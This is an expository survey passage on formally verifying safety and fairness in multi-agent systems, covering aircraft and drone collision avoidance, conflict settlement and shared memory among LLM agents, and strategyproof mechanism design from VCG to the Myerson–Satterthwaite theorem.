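In *Formal Verification of an Optimal Air Traffic Conflict Resolution and Recovery Algorithm*, Galdino, Muñoz and Ayala-Rincón use this symmetry in their proof for the KB2D algorithm. Each aircraft chooses a velocity that would make its relative path just touch a circle with a 5-mile radius around the other. If only one of them turns, they pass exactly 5 miles apart.

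We must also show that the aircraft are safe if both turn. Let v be the current relative velocity, a the relative velocity if only the ownship turns, and b the relative velocity if only the intruder turns. If both turn, the relative velocity is a + b − v. The relative velocities that lead to a conflict form a wedge pointing at the circle, and the sum of any two velocities in the wedge is also in the wedge. The current velocity v is in the wedge, so if a + b − v were too, their sum, a + b, would also be in it. But a and b both lie on or beyond the same edge, so a + b does as well. Hence a + b − v does not lead to a conflict. The argument would fail if the aircraft chose opposite edges, because a + b could then fall inside the wedge.

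Vertical manoeuvres require one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Swapping the aircraft's roles changes the sign of their altitude difference, so a rule based on that difference gives them opposite answers unless their altitudes are equal. KB3D, the three-dimensional algorithm on which KB2D is based, has a separate mechanism for breaking perfect symmetry.

### What the NASA proofs establish

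Narkawicz and Muñoz used the proof assistant PVS to check whether several published algorithms are safe when one aircraft turns and when both do. The table gives passing distances for the overtaking example, in which the aircraft would pass 1.96 miles apart if neither turned.

| Algorithm on both aircraft | Only one turns | Both turn | Always safe if both turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent path (NASA's ACCoRD, or Geometric Optimization with a full turn) | 5.00 miles | 6.85 miles | proved |
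| Modified Voltage Potential | 4.77 miles | 6.83 miles | disproved |
| Geometric Optimization with a half share each | 3.53 miles | 4.07 miles | disproved |

Modified Voltage Potential, a Dutch algorithm, passes this test when both aircraft turn, but in another encounter it leaves them less than 4.85 miles apart. Under the half-share rule, each aircraft changes only its own velocity, and the two changes do not add up to the full change in relative direction.

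The proofs also cover aircraft with different software. Modified Voltage Potential is safe when the other aircraft flies a tangent path on the matching side. A regulator could therefore require every algorithm to meet a geometric condition, without requiring all aircraft to use the same algorithm.

The theorems assume that the aircraft know each other's positions and velocities exactly, fly in straight lines and change velocity instantly. The theorem for KB2D also requires that the algorithm find a manoeuvre for both aircraft. In theory, KB3D always has at least one vertical solution if the aircraft have not already lost separation.

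All these guarantees are for two aircraft. With three, the side that is right for avoiding one may be wrong for avoiding another. Narkawicz and colleagues handle many intruders with a display that colours red any heading, speed or climb rate that leads to a conflict with any intruder. The colouring is correct for any number of intruders that keep flying straight, but there may be no safe value left. The PVS work also corrected an earlier published version that coloured some special cases wrongly.

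Work on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, relaxes some of these assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) states the system's safety theorem as a loop. On each pass, the system may give the pilot new advice only if it meets a safety condition, and then both aircraft move. If the condition holds at the start, the aircraft never collide. The proof allows for the pilot's reaction time. It also has to show that the condition is equivalent to a formula that an aircraft can compute quickly, and a new method shortened that part from over 200 proof commands to 16.

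Earlier ACAS X proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) instead models the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own decisions.

### An intruder that broadcasts nothing

A delivery drone may meet a helicopter or a paramotor that does not broadcast its position. The drone's cameras can measure the intruder's direction well but its distance poorly, and they may detect it only seconds before the closest approach. An invariant is of little use if the encounter starts in a state from which no manoeuvre is certain to work.

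*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) measured the collision risk for Amazon's MK30 drone instead of proving that collisions cannot happen. In 10,000 simulated encounters, 980 ended in a collision if the drone held its course. Steering directly away from the intruder's predicted position reduced this to 81. Steering away from the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight reduced it to 34, including nine collisions caused by the manoeuvre itself. The second method worked better because errors in the estimated distance mostly move the intruder's predicted position within that plane.

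Hot-air balloons make the overall result look better. They accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions, and the drone avoided all but one of these. For the other aircraft, 33 of 414 collisions (8%) remained. The better policy depends on the space available. With the vertical room halved to 15 metres, 8.8% of the collisions remained when the drone steered directly away, and 12.7% remained when it steered away from the plane.

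### Safe robots can still get stuck

If every robot at a crossing stops and waits for the others, they avoid collisions but none gets through. Rostomyan and colleagues prevent this with numbers that express which robots should yield to which. They prove that a complete standstill is impossible if every robot's own driving program would accelerate from rest and at least one robot has priority over all the others, because that robot then always receives a command to accelerate.

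The theorem covers any number of robots, but it does not prove that each one eventually crosses. The simulations used two robots and a central controller. When the robot with priority broke down 10 metres from the centre, the other went first. If a robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge, which is safe but leaves it waiting.

### Software agents that want the same thing

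Programs that share a limited resource face a similar problem. Suppose two agents each ask for the last free place in a room. Each request is valid when checked against the current state, but granting both breaks the limit. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) report this fault in an older version of their own software, which overbooked in all 72 tests where demand exceeded capacity.

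They then compared five ways of settling requests to move on a grid. The simplest handles requests in order of arrival and checks each against the updated state. The other four consider all requests together. One of these rejects every conflicting request, and the other three choose a winner by fixed rank, random ticket or rotating rank. None of the five broke the tested safety rules, such as the ban on two agents sharing a cell.

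However, the order of arrival changed which agents got access. When the researchers submitted the same six requests in all 720 possible orders, one arrangement with competing agents had four different outcomes. In another arrangement, each agent in a line requested the cell in front of it. The whole line could move at once if the software processed the requests together, but when it processed them in order of arrival, an agent could move only if the one ahead had already moved.

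Rejecting every conflict makes order irrelevant, but it can stop progress. The table shows the average share of agents that reached their goal within 24 rounds.

| Rule | Six agents at a doorway | Four agents visiting a shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every conflict | 31.25% | 0% |
| Order of arrival | 89.58% | 100% |
| Fixed rank | 91.67% | 100% |
| Random tickets | 90.28% | 100% |
| Rotating rank | 88.89% | 100% |

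Rejected agents may make the same requests again. At the doorway, 68.75% of agents failed to move at least eight times in a row when the software rejected all conflicting requests, compared with 6.94% under random tickets. Fixed rank did slightly better overall, but it can favour the same agent every time.

The agents in these tests followed a script. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 recorded runs with language models, but the 5,379 proposals they could analyse contained no valid competing requests for the same cell. The percentages therefore show how the rules work, not how often language models would get stuck. A model might take another route after a refusal or keep asking.

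### Conflicting entries in a shared memory

Agents can also disagree about what to write in a shared record. Many systems keep the latest entry, so a wrong claim can silently replace a correct one. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a fixed rule that gives each claim the score

Ψ = (R + C + T)/3.

R measures how recent the claim is and by default halves every 24 hours. C measures the strength of the evidence, from 0.90 for a fully relevant database record to 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion. T is the agent's past accuracy on the same subject. The rule does not use the agent's stated confidence. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system abstains, keeping the old claim active and storing the new one as a pending alternative.

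The equal weights allow recency to outweigh evidence. Suppose a day-old claim rests on a document (R = 0.5, C = 0.75), and an equally reliable agent now contradicts it without evidence (R = 1, C = 0.30). If T = 0.8 for both, the scores are 0.68 and 0.70, and the system abstains. If the old claim were two days old, its score would be 0.60 and the unsupported claim would replace it.

On a synthetic test, replacing a policy of keeping the latest entry with the rule cut wrong overwrites from 23.3% to 12.7% of decided cases, but the share of cases decided fell from 96.6% to 57.7%. On a question-answering test, wrong overwrites fell from 12.2% to 3.9%, and the share decided fell from 89.5% to 20.6%. When every abstention is counted as a failure, the rule settled fewer cases correctly than keeping the latest entry did. It therefore suits records in which a wrong entry does more harm than an unresolved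 one, provided that someone eventually deals with the pending claims.

The same inputs always give the same scores, but the final record can depend on timing. Jlassi and colleagues got the same result every time they replayed writes one at a time, but when they submitted the writes simultaneously, the result matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on the other two. No claim was lost, but the claim that counted as active varied from run to run.

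## How can one prove that lying does not pay?

Many protocols start with the agents reporting their preferences. A proof that the outcome is fair then usually covers only these reports, so the outcome may be unfair under the agents' real preferences if one of them gains by lying. In a strategyproof protocol, no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

To write this as a formula, let M be the mechanism, the rule that turns a list of reports into an outcome. Let uᵢ(t, o) be the utility of outcome o to agent i when its true preferences are t, counting any payment it makes. Then M is strategyproof if

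uᵢ(t, M(t, x)) ≥ uᵢ(t, M(r, x))

for every agent i, all true preferences t, every other report r and every list x of reports by the other agents. The first argument of uᵢ is t on both sides, because a lie changes the outcome but not what the agent wants.

### One program, two runs

Barthe and colleagues treat this inequality as a claim about two runs of one program. The program takes an agent's true preferences and its report, runs the mechanism and returns the agent's utility. In the first run the agent reports its true preferences, and in the second it can report anything. The other agents' reports are the same in both. The mechanism is strategyproof if the first run never returns a lower utility than the second.

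A counterexample to strategyproofness has to be a pair of runs, whereas a single bad run is enough to disprove a safety property. If Alice reports her true preferences and does badly, that proves nothing until we know how she would have done with another report.

### The second-price auction

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all want a piano from an estate, and the executor auctions it among them for charity. Each submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder gets the piano but pays only the second-highest bid.

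Let v be the piano's value to Alice and p the highest bid from anyone else. If she wins, she pays p and gains v − p. If she loses, she gains nothing. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, which leaves three cases:

- If v is more than p, an honest bid wins and gains v − p. Any other bid either wins with the same gain or loses and gains nothing.
- If v is less than p, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. Any other bid either loses too or wins at a price above v.
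- If v equals p, every bid gains exactly zero, however the auction breaks ties.

Say the piano is worth £600 to Alice. If the highest other bid is £500, she gains £100 by bidding £600 and the same by bidding £550, but nothing by bidding £450. If the highest other bid is £700, she gains nothing by bidding honestly, and if she bids £750 she wins the piano but ends up £100 worse off.

The proof would fail if winners paid their own bids, and two runs of the protocol provide a counterexample. Against a rival bid of £500, Alice would gain nothing by bidding her true value of £600, but she would gain £90 by bidding £510.

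It also matters that the money goes to charity. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are the only bidders and split the payment equally. The piano is worth £400 to Alice, and Bob bids £700. If Alice bids £400, Bob pays £400 and she receives £200. If she bids £600, she receives £300. The proof assumes that an agent's utility is its value for what it gets minus what it pays, so it doesn't cover a bidder who profits from another bidder paying more, or who enjoys making them do so.

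### The general rule

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to any choice among a finite set of outcomes. Each agent reports a value for every outcome, and the mechanism chooses the outcome o* with the highest total. Let Wⱼ(o) be the total reported value of outcome o to everyone except agent j. Agent j pays

pⱼ = maxₒ Wⱼ(o) − Wⱼ(o*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without j, and the second is what they actually get. So each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. With a single piano, the outcomes are its possible owners, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

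For example, three neighbours disagree about whether a shared path should run north or south of their houses:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | £50 | £0 |
| Bob | £0 | £40 |
| Carol | £0 | £30 |

South wins by £70 to £50. Without Bob, North would have won, which is worth £50 to the others. South is worth £30 to them, so Bob pays the £20 difference. By the same calculation, Carol pays £10 and Alice pays nothing. If Alice had claimed that North was worth £80 to her, North would have won, but she would have had to pay £70 for something worth £50 to her.

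To see why lying never helps, write vⱼ for agent j's true values. Its utility is

vⱼ(o*) − pⱼ = [vⱼ(o*) + Wⱼ(o*)] − maxₒ Wⱼ(o).

Agent j's report does not affect the last term. The bracket is the total value of the chosen outcome, counting j's true value. If j is honest, the mechanism chooses the outcome that maximizes this total, so a lie can only leave it unchanged or reduce it.

### A dispute procedure that fails the test

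Adjusted Winner is a procedure by Brams and Taylor for dividing several items between two parties. People have used it in divorce settlements, and New York University patented it. Each party spreads 100 points over the items, and each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. The party with the higher total then transfers items to the other until the totals are equal, starting with the item whose two point values are closest in ratio. At most one item has to be split.

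*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure whose result is envy-free and leaves the parties equally well off, judged by the values they report. By the same values, no other division would make one party better off without hurting the other. These guarantees can fail when the result is judged by the parties' true values instead.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a house and a boat. Alice's true values are 60 and 40, and Bob reports 50 and 50. If Alice is honest, she gets the house and Bob the boat, so she leads by 60 to 50. She has to give up a fraction x of the house such that

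60(1 − x) = 50 + 50x,

which makes x = 1/11. Each party ends up with about 54.5 points.

Now suppose Alice reports 51 and 49. She still gets the house, but her lead appears to be only 51 to 50. The equation becomes

51(1 − x) = 50 + 50x,

so x = 1/101. By the reports, each party now has about 50.5 points. But Alice has kept 100/101 of a house that is worth 60 to her, or about 59.4 points. Her lie has gained her nearly five points, and if Bob's report was honest, it has cost him about four.

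To lie safely, Alice needs to know what Bob will report, as with the crooked cut in cut-and-choose. If he reports 52 and 48 instead, her report of 51 and 49 gets her only the boat and a sliver of the house. Together these are worth about 41.7 points to her, whereas honesty would have given her 53.6. An honest party gets at least half by its own valuation, whatever the other reports.

Aziz and colleagues also studied the case where both parties know each other's values and act strategically. With ordinary tie-breaking rules, an exact Nash equilibrium may not exist, but there are always near-equilibria, in which neither party can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing its report. In one of these, Alice is honest and Bob reports almost the same values as hers, which limits her to about half. If the rules let one party settle ties in its own favour, exact equilibria exist. They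 are envy-free by the true values, and the parties' combined value is at least three quarters of what honesty would give them. So although the procedure is not strategyproof, manipulation does fairly limited harm to the outcome.

### Making any algorithm truthful on average

The VCG proof is short enough for a person to check. Barthe and colleagues wrote the mechanism as a program of about ten lines in HOARe², a language for claims about two runs of a program. Once they had described what its helper functions do, the tool proved truthfulness automatically. They report that this was the first formal verification of truthfulness for VCG. Earlier work in the proof assistant Isabelle had covered other properties, such as non-negative prices.

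They then verified a much harder mechanism, replica-surrogate matching (RSM), which Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian published in 2011. VCG has to find the best outcome exactly, which can take far too long, for instance when agents bid on bundles of many items. A designer may have only an algorithm A that finds reasonably good outcomes, and VCG payments don't generally make honesty the best choice when the outcome is only approximately best. RSM works with any such algorithm and is Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is best on average when the others report truthfully and their preferences follow a known distribution.

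In RSM, no agent's report goes directly into A. Each agent's report passes through the following procedure, where an agent's "type" is its private preferences:

1. Draw m − 1 types at random from the known distribution and insert the agent's reported type among them at a random position. These are the m replicas.
2. Draw m more types from the same distribution. These are the surrogates.
3. For every replica and surrogate, calculate how much an agent of the replica's type would value the outcome on average if A received the surrogate as that agent's report.
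4. Treat the replicas as buyers and the surrogates as goods, and use VCG to match them one to one.
5. Give A the surrogate matched with the agent's replica, and charge the agent the VCG price.

Suppose A schedules jobs on a shared machine, and Alice's job is urgent. With m = 2, the values might be:

| Replica | Urgent surrogate | Relaxed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, urgent | 10 | 4 |
| Random draw, relaxed | 5 | 3 |

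VCG gives Alice the urgent surrogate, because 10 + 3 is more than 4 + 5. Without her, the other replica would get 5 instead of 3, so she pays the difference of 2 and has a utility of 8. If she claimed that her job was relaxed, both replicas would report values of 5 and 3. A tie-break would then give her either the urgent surrogate at the same price or the relaxed one, which is free but worth only 4 to her.

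The proof that honesty is best has two parts. The first shows that the procedure preserves the distribution of types. An honest agent reports a type drawn from the distribution, so all m replicas are independent draws and the agent's own is indistinguishable from the others. VCG pairs the replicas one to one with m surrogates that are also independent draws. The surrogate paired with the agent's randomly placed replica is therefore also a random draw from the distribution.

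So when the others are honest, the surrogates A receives on their behalf have the same distribution as real types, and the averages in step 3 are exactly Alice's expected values for each surrogate. VCG is truthful for those values, so she cannot do better by lying for any fixed set of random draws. She therefore cannot do better on average over the draws either.

### Checking the proof by machine

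Barthe and colleagues first wrote a program that computes one agent's expected utility when the others are honest. The program takes the agent's true type and the agent's report as separate inputs. It also takes the random draws as an input, so two runs can use the same draws.

Next they added annotations, which are statements about the values a variable can have. A subscript marks the run, so the main claim consists of three annotations:

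- type₁ = type₂
- report₁ = type₁
- utility₁ ≥ utility₂

The second run's report is unconstrained, so it can be any lie. Other annotations state the steps of the argument, for example that VCG is truthful and that the other agents' surrogates follow the right distribution. A few are axioms, including one that if a quantity is never larger than another, its average isn't larger either.

HOARe² turned the annotated program into a list of logical formulas that together imply the claim. SMT solvers proved all but three, on which they ran out of time. The researchers proved two of these, which they describe as uninteresting, in the proof assistant Coq.

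The third was that the procedure preserves the distribution. To prove this, they used EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for showing that two programs are equivalent by rewriting one into the other. They started with a program that draws a type and runs the procedure on it. The main rewriting step moves the random choice of position from before the VCG matching to after it. After this step, the program picks at random from a list of independent draws, which is equivalent to making a single draw.

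The proof covers every algorithm A and every distribution of types, so nobody has to repeat it for a new application. It assumes that the mechanism uses the exact averages in step 3. A working system would often have to estimate them from samples, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting errors.

One of the researchers later criticised the method in *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design* (Jouvelot and Gallego Arias, 2022). Jouvelot and Gallego Arias object that custom tools are hard to trust and maintain, that the solvers produce no certificate for a small kernel to check, and that a long list of axioms can easily become contradictory. Their alternative is mech.v, a library written entirely in Coq. It contains proofs that the second-price auction and VCG are truthful, and counterexamples for auctions that are not, including the one in which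 winners pay their own bids.

Jouvelot and Gallego Arias also show how to reuse a proof. A version of VCG for selling several search advertising slots at once has its own, faster price formula. Proving this version truthful directly is cumbersome, so they proved that it gives the same results as general VCG on suitably translated bids. Any profitable lie in the advertising auction would then translate into a profitable lie in general VCG, which they had already ruled out. The library covers only deterministic mechanisms, so it could not yet express RSM, and its version of VCG assumes a single best outcome.

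### Mechanisms that participants can check

A mechanism may be strategyproof without its users believing that it is. Barthe and colleagues cite a study of school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Many parents heard this advice, but few trusted it. In an Israeli system that matches psychology students with graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, although honesty was a dominant strategy.

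Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, therefore looked for mechanisms whose truthfulness a participant's computer can check quickly without anyone supplying a proof. Their test case is a dispute over where to build a shared facility on a line. Each agent reports its location and wants the facility as close as possible, and nobody pays anything.

Suppose three villages on a road, at kilometres 0, 2 and 10, need a clinic, and each reports its location. If the rule takes the average of the reports, the clinic goes to kilometre 4. The last village can claim to be at kilometre 28, which moves the clinic to kilometre 10, where the village actually is. If the rule takes the median, the clinic goes to kilometre 2. The last village can't pull it closer, because any report of 2 or more leaves the median at 2, and a report below 2 would move the clinic further away.

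Brânzei and Procaccia represent such rules as decision trees. Each branching compares two reported locations, and each leaf places the facility at a weighted average of the reports. The average rule is a single leaf. For every agent and every pair of leaves, the checking algorithm looks for two runs that differ only in that agent's report, where the true report leads to the first leaf, and the lie leads to the second and brings the facility at least one unit closer to the agent.

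All of these conditions are linear, so linear programming, a standard method, can determine whether such a pair exists in time that grows polynomially with the number of agents and the size of the tree. Requiring a lie to gain a full unit doesn't make the test miss smaller gains, because the locations can be scaled up. If a lie gains only a tenth of a unit, multiplying all the locations by ten raises the gain to a full unit.

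Truthfulness is easy to check only if the tree is small. Some truthful rules, such as the median, achieve the lowest possible total distance, but Brânzei and Procaccia proved that with n agents, deterministic truthful trees of polynomial size can be worse by a factor of order n/log n. Small randomized trees can come within any chosen percentage of the lowest total, and they remain truthful even for an agent that knows the coin tosses in advance.

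### Testing without seeing the rules

For agents that can run a mechanism but not read its code, Barthe and colleagues describe a 2005 sampling test by Mu'alem. It applies when an agent's preferences are a single number, such as the value of the piano. Payments that make honesty a dominant strategy then exist exactly when the allocation rule is monotone, which in an auction means that raising a bid never turns a win into a loss. The test runs the rule on random inputs and looks for violations of monotonicity. If the agents' values are uniformly random, the test can establish that suitable payments make honesty best with probability 1 − ε, using a number of runs that grows polynomially in 1/ε.

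The remaining ε is a weakness in a dispute. Suppose an auction always gives the piano to the highest bidder, except that a bid of exactly £613 loses. If bids are whole pounds up to £1,000, testing random bids reveals the flaw about once in a thousand tries. But real values are not uniformly random, and an agent who values the piano at £613 always has a reason to lie.

### Logics of strategies

Model checkers can test a mechanism automatically if it has finitely many states and the agents have finitely many possible preferences. Alternating-time temporal logic, which researchers used for contract signing, can express that an agent has a strategy for reaching a goal. But defining a dominant strategy requires naming two strategies and comparing their results, which this logic can't do.

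Strategy Logic can, because it treats strategies as variables. Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*, use a version in which formulas have numerical values, so that they can refer to utilities. Strategy s is dominant for agent a if

∀t [ (a, tₐ)(others, t₋ₐ) ◇(end ∧ uₐ) ≤ (a, s)(others, t₋ₐ) ◇(end ∧ uₐ) ]

Here (a, s) means "agent a follows strategy s", t is a list of alternative strategies for all the agents, t₋ₐ is that list without a's strategy, and ◇(end ∧ uₐ) is a's utility when the run ends. The formula again compares two runs that differ only in what one agent does. If s is honest reporting, and the formula holds for every agent and all preferences, the mechanism is strategyproof.

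The same logic can describe mechanisms with several rounds, such as a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it. Maubert and colleagues proved that model checking is PSPACE-complete if strategies depend only on the current state. The memory it needs therefore grows polynomially with the size of the model, though the time may grow exponentially. The model can also be huge, because it has a starting state for every combination of preferences. If each bidder has 100 possible values, there are a million combinations for three bidders and 10²⁰ for ten.

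Checking Bayesian incentive compatibility this way is harder still. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) uses a probabilistic version of the logic, which can compare expected utilities and describe randomized mechanisms. The upper bound on the method's memory use is exponential in the size of the system and triply exponential in the length of the formula. Particular cases may need much less, but the bound suggests that the method suits small mechanisms.

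| Method | What it covers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-run verification (Barthe and colleagues) | any number of agents, infinitely many preferences, honesty that is best on average | an expert writes annotations and proves the hardest steps |
| Proof in Coq (Jouvelot and Gallego Arias) | any number of agents, deterministic mechanisms | an expert writes the proof |
| Linear programming (Brânzei and Procaccia) | decision trees for placing a facility, with every possible location | automatic and fast, but small deterministic trees can give poor outcomes |
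| Sampling (Mu'alem) | preferences that are a single number | needs no access to the code, but can miss rare failures |
| Strategy Logic (Maubert and colleagues) | finitely many preferences, several rounds | automatic, with memory polynomial in a model that may be huge |
| Probabilistic Strategy Logic (Mittelmann and colleagues) | the same, with random choices and averages | automatic, with an exponential memory bound or worse |

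Restricting the logic to one kind of mechanism can reduce the computation needed for verification. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) studies auctions in which sellers pay buyers to invite their friends. In one example, a seller with a budget of 5 can sell an item for 2 and end up with 7, or spend the 5 on an invitation that brings in a buyer who will pay 9, and end up with 9.

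For a given network and given payments by the sellers, a model checker can determine in polynomial time whether any seller would do better by paying someone else, provided the auction's own rules are quick to compute. Deciding whether any sequence of payments by the sellers reaches a shared goal is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on some networks. Model checking becomes PSPACE-complete if the formula also describes what some sellers can achieve against the others. Galimullin and colleagues treat the buyers' values as fixed and known, so their results cover the sellers' strategies but not whether buyers have a reason to lie.

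A more ambitious use of these logics is to have a computer design the mechanism. In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues start from a specification in Strategy Logic and search for a mechanism that satisfies it. They solve the problem in two cases, when the number of actions is bounded and when the agents move in turn. The search can find nothing, because for some combinations of requirements no truthful mechanism exists.

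## Which guarantees cannot be had together?

A specification can include properties that are each achievable alone but that no mechanism can satisfy together, and several theorems identify such combinations. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the agents and the rules, so a designer whose specification includes one of these combinations has to give up a property or an assumption.

### Choosing among three or more outcomes

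Suppose five neighbours vote on what to do with a shared plot. Two want a car park, two want a garden and the fifth, Carol, wants a playground. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. If Carol votes honestly, the car park wins on the tie-break. She prefers the garden to the car park, so she should vote for the garden, which would then win.

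Another voting rule might fix this case, but it would fail in others. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers deterministic rules that take a ranking from each agent and return one outcome. If at least three outcomes are attainable and agents may have any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the same agent always gets its favourite attainable outcome. With two outcomes the theorem does not apply, and majority voting is strategyproof.

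Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a short proof. A group of agents is decisive if an outcome wins whenever everyone in the group ranks it first. A strategyproof rule under which every outcome can win must choose an outcome that all agents rank first, a fact that *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) also uses. The group of all agents is therefore decisive. Ninjbat shows that every decisive group of two or more agents contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single agent, who is the dictator.

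The proof relies on a lemma about a group G and an outcome a. Suppose a wins when everyone in G ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. Then a wins whenever G ranks it first, whatever the others report. To see why, change the ballots one at a time:

- If a member of G switches to another ballot with a on top and a stops winning, that member would gain by going back to the old ballot.
- If an outsider switches and a stops winning, the outsider could have gained by casting the new ballot as a lie, since the old one ranked a last.

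Both contradict strategyproofness. A similar argument extends the result from a to every other outcome, so G is decisive.

Suppose a decisive group includes Alice. Suppose also that Alice and everyone outside the group rank a first and b last, while the rest of the group rank b first and a last. Another lemma shows that either a or b must win. If b wins, the rest of the group is decisive, because everyone else ranked b last. If a wins, a longer chain of ballot changes shows that Alice alone is decisive.

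The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that someone can gain by lying in some situation, which might be very rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that, when a rule chooses among three outcomes, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or close to having only two possible outcomes.

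One way to avoid the theorem is to restrict the preferences that agents may have. VCG assumes that each agent's utility is its value for the outcome minus its payment, and it requires monetary payments. The median rule for placing a clinic assumes that each village always wants the clinic closer. If that assumption fails, a village may gain by lying. Suppose the villages are at kilometres 0, 2 and 10. The last village's first choice is kilometre 10, but it prefers kilometre 0, where its bus stops, to kilometre 2. Honest reports put the clinic at kilometre 2. If the last village claims to be at kilometre 0, the median moves to kilometre 0, which that village prefers.

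A protocol can also pick one agent at random and let that agent decide. Nobody gains by lying, and the rule treats everyone equally, but an outcome that almost everyone dislikes can win. Gibbard proved in 1977 that a rule must choose the deciding agent by lottery if no lie can raise an agent's expected utility under any utilities that fit its ranking, and if the rule never chooses an outcome when another is better for some agents and worse for none.

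### Trading without a subsidy

Payments create a separate problem. Suppose a seller owns a piano, a buyer wants it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Each value is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £600. An efficient mechanism transfers the piano exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

VCG achieves this by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value. If the piano is worth £200 to the seller and £500 to the buyer, the buyer pays £200 and the seller receives £500. Neither party's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying, but an outsider has to provide the missing £300. The two values differ by £200 on average, and the buyer's value is higher half the time, so the average subsidy is £100. With values on a scale from 0 to 1, the average subsidy is 1/6.

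No other payments can reduce this shortfall. On the same scale, a buyer with value b trades with probability b under an efficient mechanism, since that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, b + δ, could pretend to have value b and get that buyer's expected utility plus δ × b. Honesty must give at least as much, so expected utity has to rise with b at a rate of at least b. A buyer with value 0 must expect at least 0, or it would refuse to take part. A buyer with value b therefore expects at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average.

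Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the general theorem. It assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that their values are independent, and that each value has a positive probability density over an interval. If the two intervals overlap, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and voluntary without a subsidy. "Voluntary" means that each party, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part. The smallest sufficient subsidy is

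∫ F_S(t) (1 − F_B(t)) dt,

where F_S(t) and F_B(t) are the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are at most t, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. In the uniform case it is ∫ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6.

The theorem covers every bargaining protocol, including those with many rounds of offers. For any equilibrium of a protocol, one can build a mechanism in which both parties report their values and the mechanism carries out their equilibrium strategies for them. Reporting honestly is an equilibrium of this mechanism, because a party that gained by lying would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original protocol. This argument is called the revelation principle.

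The condition on densities is necessary. Suppose the seller's value is £1 or £4 and the buyer's is £0 or £3, each with probability one half. At a fixed price of £2, they trade whenever trade is efficient. Spreading even a small probability over all the values in between makes efficiency impossible again.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. In a game that Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed, both parties name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, most sellers ask for more than the piano is worth to them, and most buyers offer less. A seller who values it at £300 asks £350 and a buyer who values it at £400 offers about £317, so they don't trade and a gain of £100 is lost. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £150. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this equilibrium achieves the highest total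 gains possible when values are uniformly distributed.

| Rule, with uniform values from £0 to £600 | When they trade | Share of possible gains | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | the buyer's value is higher | 100% | £100 |
| Midpoint of two named prices | the buyer's value is at least £150 higher | 84% | none |
| Fixed price of £300 | the seller's value is below £300 and the buyer's above | 75% | none |
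| The seller names a final price | the buyer's value is above the midpoint of £600 and the seller's value | 75% | none |

Other distributions can cause larger losses. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best mechanism without a subsidy achieves at least half the possible gains if the values are independent and the expected gains are finite. For some distributions it achieves barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case lay between 0.317 and 0.736 of the possible gains.

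The best mechanism depends on the distributions of the buyer's and seller's values, and honesty is their best strategy only on average. A fixed price, by contrast, makes honesty a dominant strategy. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem of Hagerty and Rogerson that covers several broad classes of rules. Within those classes, fixed prices, possibly drawn at random, are the only mechanisms that give both traders dominant strategies, never leave either regretting taking part, and balance the budget exactly. If the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the medians achieves at least half the possible gains.

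A designer can also give up one of the other requirements. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found mechanisms that are efficient and balance the budget, but some parties would expect to lose and have to be compelled to take part. Another option is to let the mechanism collect more from the two traders than it pays out. According to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026), this can leave the traders better off than any posted price would when their values are correlated.

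### Truthful cake cutting

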